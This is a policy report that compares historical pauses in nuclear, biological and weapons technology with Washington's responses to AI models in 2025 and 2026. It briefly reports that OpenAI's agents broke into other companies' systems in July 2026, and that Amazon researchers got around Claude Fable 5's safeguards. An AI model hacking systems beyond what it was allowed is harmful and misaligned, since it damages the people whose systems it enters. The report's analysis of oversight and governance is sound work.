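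The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the bomb was probably feasible and within Soviet competence, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts that some advocates thought giving up the bomb would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

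Nobody in this argument knew much about the Soviet programme. The six advisers thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, while McMahon warned that Stalin might have it within three years, two years "or even less". In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its power from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one comparable in design to the American weapon. McMahon had been too alarmed and the advisers too relaxed, but Truman could not have known this in 1949. Wrongly choosing to build would waste money and worsen the arms race, but most of his military advisers were more concerned about wrongly choosing to wait, which might leave the country exposed.

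Political pressure also favoured acceleration. Lilienthal warned Truman in a memorandum that McMahon's committee was preparing to act and that public discussion was inescapable. The advisers who favoured restraint wanted that discussion and asked the government to declassify enough information to make it possible. But they made their case in secret documents, so they could not build public support before the president decided.

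On 31 January 1950, 130 days after announcing the Soviet atomic test, Truman (1950) said in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The mild wording could be read as describing no change. The New York Review of Books contrasts it with the next day's headline in *The New York Times*, which said Truman had ordered the bomb built, and reports that he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March. Between the statement and that order, Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

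Officials had seen the danger of approving the work a little at a time. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the policy review that Truman ordered on the day of his announcement, includes a question from the paper that had recommended the review, about whether a programme to find out if the bomb was feasible would prejudge the larger decisions. The programme largely did prejudge them, because once the work had a budget and a deadline, stopping it would have required a new decision by the president.

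### What the decision produced

The AEC asked Congress for an extra $260 million for the programme, and in July 1950 Truman asked the chemical company DuPont to build new reactors. DuPont built them beside the Savannah River in South Carolina. But calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design would need far more tritium than he had thought, and probably wouldn't work even then. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach.

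As the first full test approached in 1952, Bush proposed postponing it so that the two sides could try to agree not to test such weapons. The government went ahead, and on 1 November it exploded a device in the Pacific with a force of more than ten megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The device was far too heavy and elaborate to use as a weapon, but it proved that the principle worked.

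Historians and participants have long argued over whether the United States missed a chance to hold back from building the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The American physicist Herbert York argued that waiting would have been safe even if the Soviet Union went ahead. In his view, American planes could have detected the Soviet test of 1953, and the United States could have started its own programme then, while its growing stock of atomic bombs deterred an attack.

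The two views are compatible. Sakharov did not witness Stalin's deliberations, but he had little reason to side with the American hawks, and his account makes it likely that the pledge Fermi and Rabi wanted would have failed. York's argument implies that trying it would have carried little risk. Washington never proposed the pledge, so the hydrogen bomb is weak evidence that rivals always refuse such offers and much stronger evidence that a government may decide not to make them.

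### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear its signal. The satellite was harmless, but the rocket that launched it could also carry a warhead across an ocean.

This time the main advocate of restraint was the president. Dwight Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his fears about national security by "one iota". He had some reason for confidence. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the US Army could probably have launched a satellite that year if the administration had let it. The Soviet Union could also hardly object to American spy satellites after sending Sputnik over other countries. Eisenhower could not explain much of this publicly without revealing the flights. He also thought that a spending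 panic would damage the economy on which American strength depended.

Eisenhower soon abandoned that position. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. In December an American rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press. Newspapers treated the Soviet successes as a national humiliation, and Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings on the country's missile and space programmes. A panel that Eisenhower had appointed before Sputnik urged a vast increase in spending on missiles and fallout shelters. He rejected most of the shelter programme, but somebody leaked the panel's alarming conclusions.

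Within a year of the launch, the United States had created three lasting programmes:

- The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to manage ambitious military research, with about $520 million to start.
- Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, in July. NASA spent about $400 million in the fiscal year 1960 and $5.9 billion in 1966, by which time it was preparing to land astronauts on the Moon.
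- The National Defense Education Act, which he signed in September, provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

Eisenhower limited the reaction but did not prevent it. He kept civilian space research out of military hands and refused some of the largest requests. Most of the later growth came under his successors. The education act also owed less to Sputnik than its name suggests. Officials and members of Congress had wanted federal money for education for years, and after Sputnik they could argue for it on defence grounds.

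American fears about Soviet missiles went well beyond the evidence. In 1958, American intelligence estimates allowed for 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within about four years, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Spy satellites began to return photographs in August 1960, and in September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was in fact ahead. But its missile expansion was already under way and continued, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

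### What changes when private companies cause the shock

A rival's success set off all three accelerations, and in each case a plan was ready. The Soviet Union already had a nuclear laboratory, Teller was already advocating the hydrogen bomb, and the education lobby already had its bills. The shocks gave these projects money and political support they could not have won in an ordinary year. This suggests that the response to a capability shock can be predicted by looking at what officials and companies are already asking for.

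Secrecy and poor verification also pushed governments to speed up. When officials could not see what a rival was doing, they tended to assume the worst, and doing so carried little political risk. AI may be harder to monitor than nuclear testing in one respect. Fermi and Rabi could rely on planes to detect a bomb test by collecting fallout, but a training run releases no such debris.

The precedents fit a foreign AI breakthrough much better than a domestic shock. Commentators made this comparison when they called the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 model a "Sputnik moment". When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, the danger came from an American laboratory, not from a foreign rival's progress as it had in 1949.

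Who owns the technology also affects what happens if a president does nothing. The AEC controlled the bomb laboratories and had no commercial market for a hydrogen bomb, so without Truman's order and public money there would have been no crash programme, at least for a while. AI companies already have their own money, customers and reasons to race, so after a domestic shock they would continue developing AI rapidly unless the president made them pause.

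## When have governments paused a technology?

Governments have sometimes stopped companies that had money and customers and wanted to continue. The Fukushima nuclear disaster is a useful case because many governments faced the same shock in the same week and responded differently. Biologists and rival nuclear powers have also tried pauses, which lasted for very different lengths of time.

### Three governments after Fukushima

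On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling system at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its six reactors melted down. According to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout* (2021), the accident made even keen supporters of nuclear power doubt themselves, because Japan had a reputation for high safety standards.

Three days later, Germany announced a moratorium that took its seven oldest reactors offline for three months while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth was already offline. The lower house of parliament then backed a full phase-out by a large majority, and the upper house approved it on 8 July (*German parliament backs nuclear exit by 2022*, 2011). The law of 6 August closed those eight for good and required the other nine to close by the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government kept the last three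 running until April 2023.

New evidence about German reactors doesn't explain this decision. *After Fukushima*, an account by BASE, the German office for nuclear waste safety, notes that Germany's report for a European stress test found the country's plants highly robust against outside events and safety system failures.

Earlier politics explains much more. Germans had protested against nuclear power since the early 1970s, and a 2002 law had already banned new plants and limited how much electricity the old ones could produce. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Five states run by opposition parties challenged the extension in court a month before the Fukushima accident (Breitenbach 2011, *Nuclear energy timeline*). The August 2011 law largely cancelled the extension and restored the 2002 limits. Merkel could reverse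 course quickly because those limits had been German law until a few months earlier.

Angela Merkel also had elections to think about when she decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. Within weeks of the accident, her party lost the conservative state of Baden-Württemberg to Germany's first Green state premier. The Mail & Guardian reported that support for her party had crumbled in five regional elections that year and that one of her own MPs called the phase-out "knee-jerk politics". The energy companies sued, and about ten years later the government agreed to pay them €2.4 billion.

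China also acted within days. On 16 March its cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals for new plants and ordered inspections of existing ones, according to Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011). Existing reactors kept running, and companies kept building 25 more. World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants* adds that the government held back four approved units due to start construction that year. An equivalent policy for AI would stop companies from building new data centres but let them keep training models in the ones they had.

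China's suspension of nuclear project approvals lasted 19 months. In October 2012 the government announced that it would approve a "small number" of projects each year, using only newer and safer designs, as World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reports. Until 2015 they would all be on the coast. Lan's *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (2012) notes that officials had expected as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015. The pause therefore changed what China built and where, but the government never intended to give up nuclear power.

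The United States kept issuing licences after the Fukushima accident. On 9 February 2012, eleven months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They were the first approved for construction in over 30 years, according to EIA's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves construction of first nuclear units in 30 years* (2012). The commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, wanted the licence to require the plant to meet every safety standard the commission adopted because of Fukushima. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the other four commissioners overruled him, arguing that they already had the power to change the standards later. By then the developers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing the site. The reactor design could also keep a reactor cool for three days without power or an operator, so supporters could argue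 that it already dealt with what had gone wrong in Japan.

Dependence on nuclear power does not explain these choices well. Nuclear plants supplied 23% of Germany's electricity and about a fifth of America's, so the two countries had similar amounts to lose. Physics Today's *China suspends approval of new nuclear power plants* (2011) reports that China got only 2% of its electricity from nuclear plants. China could easily delay new plants, but its leaders wanted many more to meet growing demand.

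*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, a comparison of 12 democracies, suggests that a shock is more likely to change policy when opponents of the existing policy mobilise intensely. Germany, which had such a movement and a party to represent it, decided to phase out nuclear power after the accident. Most countries did not, and the number of reactors planned, proposed or under construction worldwide rose slightly over the following year, from 547 to 558. If AI follows the same pattern, a shock will lead to a lasting pause mainly in countries where a strong movement already wants one.

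### Recombinant DNA

Scientists have also asked for a pause before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

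The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. Potentially more dangerous experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The group continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments.

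The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these ideas into federal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound scientists who received NIH grants but not private companies. Congress debated broader laws but passed none. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than feared, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

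This pause had some unusual advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and their scientists could do other experiments while they waited. The biotechnology industry hardly existed. A similar letter from AI researchers would reach companies that already earn billions of dollars from the technology.

### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made a dangerous bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and many other scientists objected.

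The American government acted three years later, after accidents in its own laboratories. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. These accidents made it harder to claim that the best laboratories never made mistakes, although neither involved a gain-of-function experiment.

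On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such experiments to pause them voluntarily. Scientists could still study natural strains, and the head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later let about half of them continue.

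The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing the riskiest proposals case by case before funding them. Scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk.

The pause on gain-of-function research shows that a government can respond to an accident by restricting work that did not cause it. After a serious AI incident, a government might restrict every frontier laboratory even if only one was at fault. But the US government paused gain-of-function research mainly by withholding grants, and it could not do the same to companies that pay for their own AI research.

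### Rivals who tried to stop together

American and German officials could make all of these pauses without a rival's agreement. Nuclear weapons were much harder to restrain. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing an international body to control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The negotiations had effectively failed by the end of the year.

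Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on growing hostility, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb ten months before the plan was presented, and it asked him to abandon that effort while the United States still had the only bombs. If American laboratories were ahead in AI, an agreement that froze American and Chinese laboratories at their current levels would similarly ask China to stay behind.

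In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and fallout from tests was turning up in milk. The United States and Britain stopped testing when talks on a test ban opened on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in the first days of November.

The informal moratorium on nuclear testing had no inspectors, but it lasted 34 months. Negotiators failed to turn it into a treaty in that time. New American data suggested that a country could hide small underground tests more easily than experts had thought, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. Soviet leaders regarded these as a cover for spying. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Three months later the Soviet Union shot down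 an American U-2 spy plane, and a planned summit collapsed.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test. AI laboratories could also prepare during a pause, by stockpiling chips and developing better training methods. Researchers call the result a compute overhang, and it could allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

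The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and afterwards their leaders wanted a nuclear test ban much more. But they still disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In the summer of 1963, after ten days of negotiations, they agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments.

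The test ban lasted, and it greatly reduced fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved nearly all their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Boudreaux and colleagues see a similar role for fear in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both would gain from limiting the spread of the bomb. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

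### Technologies that states did not pursue

States may hold back from new technologies more often than famous arms races suggest. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". Edward Teller, the advocate of the hydrogen bomb, also planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Maas later counted about 160 candidate cases, though he said many needed much more research.

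AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for people or organisations that could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm it might do to others. The group has investigated three cases:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming. Scientists and campaigners have prevented most experiments.
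- Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive, at a cost of billions of dollars a year and many lives.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought forward Covid vaccines by more than a month. No company ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Scientists have particular influence while a field is young. Opponents of a technology cite memorable disasters for decades, although it is hard to tell how much the disasters cause the opposition. Regulators have a strong reason to be cautious because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but gives them little credit for approving something that works. Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development. For example,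 when companies built fewer reactors, they learned less about building them cheaply.

Both projects searched specifically for cases of restraint, and AI Impacts finds its cases partly by brainstorming and asking people for suggestions. Neither has a matching list of tempting technologies that states did pursue, so neither can show how common restraint is. Maas replies that his list could be too short, because failures of arms control are easy to remember while an unbuilt weapon may leave hardly any record. That is a fair reason to doubt claims that states always race, but it doesn't show how often they hold back.

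The nuclear weapons cases in *Paths Untaken* partly avoid this problem because they include programmes that continued as well as those that were abandoned. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 such programmes and abandoned most of them. But several of the states that stopped could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, and neither superpower stopped. The states that continued therefore matter more to a question about Washington and Beijing than the majority that stopped.

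A second difficulty is working out why a technology was held back. Some technologies on Maas's list were held back by cost, political infighting or doubts about whether they would work. He suggests that early electric cars declined because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries seem a more likely reason. AI Impacts has a similar doubt about its own cases, because it is easier to resist a technology when the profits would go to somebody else. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as cleaner air, and faster vaccines might not have earned their makers much more money.

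### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

The table compares the main pauses on the conditions that seem to have mattered most. In every case a small number of governments, companies or funders could stop most of the work.

| Case | Visible harm | Substitute | Strategic value | Could others check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | High | Only with intrusive inspections | Failed |
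| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes | Few | High | Partly | Collapsed after 34 months |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Underground tests | High | Yes | Lasted |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | Other experiments | Seemed low | Partly | Rules replaced it after seven months |
| US gain-of-function pause | Yes, from related accidents | Studies of natural strains | Fairly low | Yes, through grants | Review process replaced it after three years |
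| German nuclear phase-out | Yes | Other sources of power | Low | Yes | Lasted |

Visible harm helped several pauses, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. The Baruch Plan failed despite Hiroshima, and biologists paused before anyone fell ill. The last two columns are more informative. When strategic value was high, the only limit that lasted was one each side could check for itself. Six cases chosen for their interest can't prove a rule, but they suggest what to look for in AI.

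Frontier AI has already caused visible harm, most clearly when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026. But that incident had nothing like the effect of Hiroshima, and several works that Hatz reviews note that countries have no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI. A larger disaster might change this quickly, though governments could still draw very different conclusions from it, as they did from Fukushima.

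If a government stopped companies from training new AI models, the existing ones would be a partial substitute. Customers could keep using them, much as Germans kept using electricity after their country closed its nuclear plants, but an army or laboratory that wanted the next model would have no substitute. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an online essay about AI regulation, argues that AI will be harder to restrict than nuclear power because a company can train and release a model within a year and may recover its costs within a few more. The losses from a pause would therefore appear sooner, and more companies would complain about them.

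Only a few companies build frontier models, so a government that wanted a pause could easily find the ones it needed to stop. But anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz includes, point out that this problem has no direct equivalent in nuclear technology.

The comparison with past pauses is least encouraging on strategic value. Maas argues that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to produce benefits, had no profitable uses along the way, belonged to one institution or aroused public dislike. He finds these features weak or missing in AI. In biology, Western researchers were willing to pause work that a state seeking weapons had reason to pursue. AI Impacts gives Soviet biological weapons as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people considered unethical, and that programme continued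 after the Soviet Union had signed a treaty against such weapons.

A pause on AI would depend heavily on limits that inspectors can check, and researchers disagree about whether such limits are possible. Many of the researchers Hatz reviews doubt that inspectors could keep track of software that changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. Baker, whom she also covers, thinks inspection could become manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Chips are physical objects made by a small number of companies, but they give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

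Hatz defends the nuclear comparison despite these differences, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to base forecasts on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the comparison partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Those shared intuitions make the argument easier to follow, but they don't make the United States and China more likely to behave as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

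If the two governments copied the 1963 treaty, they would probably start by restricting activities that each can observe in the other country. Public releases are easy to observe, but training inside a guarded data centre is hard to detect. A ban on releasing more capable models could therefore be the easiest agreement to reach, and it would leave both countries free to keep building them in private.

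## How did Washington respond to new models from January 2025 to June 2026?

The US government has already faced a foreign AI breakthrough, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and a domestic one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. After R1 it continued with plans to build faster. After Mythos it began to influence who could use new models, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw a product three days after release.

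### DeepSeek and the plans already under way

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. Investors worried that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed, and on 27 January Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

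Trump, his AI adviser David Sacks, and his nominee for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, all treated DeepSeek's R1 as a reason to compete harder. Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries" and said cheaper methods could help American companies too. Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained its model on answers from OpenAI's models. Lutnick told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the export controls on Nvidia's chips and that this had to end.

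Much of the policy that followed had started before R1 or had other causes. President Biden had signed an order on data centres and clean power on 14 January. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025), Harris presented it as a way to keep America's competitive advantage. Trump signed his order on removing barriers to AI three days after R1's release but four days before Nvidia's shares fell. The order gave officials 180 days to write a plan, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025).

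The resulting AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, proposed more than 90 federal actions, by CIO Dive's count. In its introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio called the AI race "America's to win". The day the plan was released, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI. R1 probably made it easier to win support for the plan, but officials would have had to give the president one that month anyway.

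Export controls are somewhat more likely to have been a response to new models. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Lutnick's complaint about DeepSeek makes it plausible that the requirement was connected to the company's models. But in July the administration agreed to let the sales resume. It had also repealed a Biden rule that capped chip exports country by country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's explanation that the rule had "stifled American innovation".

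Washington's clearest response to Chinese models was modest. The Action Plan asked the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to examine them, and in September 2025 CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's models and rated them behind American ones in performance and security. As after Sputnik, the shock mainly strengthened projects that already had sponsors.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the second week of April 2026 and withheld it from the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in software, including open-source code that experts had examined for decades, and could then combine several flaws into a working attack without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own software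 before attackers had anything similar. It later added about 40 more companies in consultation with American security agencies.

The Treasury reacted at once. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said many of the bankers were already in Washington and Bessent wanted to be sure they knew about the risk, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

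Ten days later Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met with Dario Amodei, although the government was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The White House called the talks "productive and constructive". According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026), Trump replied "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about the meeting, and the White House was moving to give federal agencies access to Mythos.

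Officials therefore wanted to use Mythos as well as guard against it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June that the NSA was using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. That would give the government a strong reason to want Anthropic to keep improving its models, even while officials worried about who else had them.

On 5 May the administration announced that several developers had voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test new models before release, according to EY. The Cairo Review adds that Google, Microsoft and xAI were joining OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Commerce Department took down its page about the agreements soon after publishing it.

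Nobody clearly led the response. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (2026) that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly on Mythos. Sacks had left his White House post earlier in the year. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Wiles, the chief of staff, who did not usually handle AI, as receptive to Bessent's fears for the financial system. In the first weeks after a domestic shock, policy depended heavily on which official was most alarmed and how easily that person could reach Wiles.

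### An order withdrawn and rewritten

By May, officials had drafted an executive order that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support for it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). On 21 May, Trump called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

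Several news organisations reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had objected. Musk denied pressing for the delay, according to PYMNTS. *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that some sources attributed the delay to several chief executives being unable to attend the ceremony. Trump's explanation deserves the most weight because he gave it in public and the revised order cut back the part he might have expected to slow companies down.

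He signed that version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable changes from the May draft. The signed version cut the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14) and added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult.

The official text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

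1. Agencies have 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may then choose those partners together.

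Companies' participation is voluntary at every step. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a dangerous ability to help design a virus or automate AI research would not qualify a model.

Much of the rest of the order concerns cyber defence. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched the clearinghouse in July. The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

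The promise not to license models limited only what agencies could do under that section of the order. A standard clause later in the order preserved the powers they already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both products used the same underlying model but that Fable had much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests they flagged as potentially dangerous, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

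Some officials distrusted Anthropic before the release. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off one telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls.

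Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week. Its researchers found a way around some of the model's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell Bessent, and he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, but the government acted only against Anthropic's.

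On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. Its central instruction, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or providing it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

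An order about foreigners had this effect because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. If it had blocked only users abroad, it would still have served foreign nationals in the United States and risked criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

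The government could move this quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it now needs a licence without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. National Law Review describes this letter as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

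### What the government feared

Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards and get enough help to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had then refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials reportedly also feared unauthorised Chinese access, though the Cairo Review doubts that this fear was a main reason.

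Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. The company wrote that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said it had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, known flaws. It argued that if the government treated every such bypass as grounds for a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model, because nobody knew how to build safeguards that never failed.

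Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker might use a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do this too. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting Fable back on the market. But if the results are right, cutting foreigners off from Fable did little to keep this ability from them.

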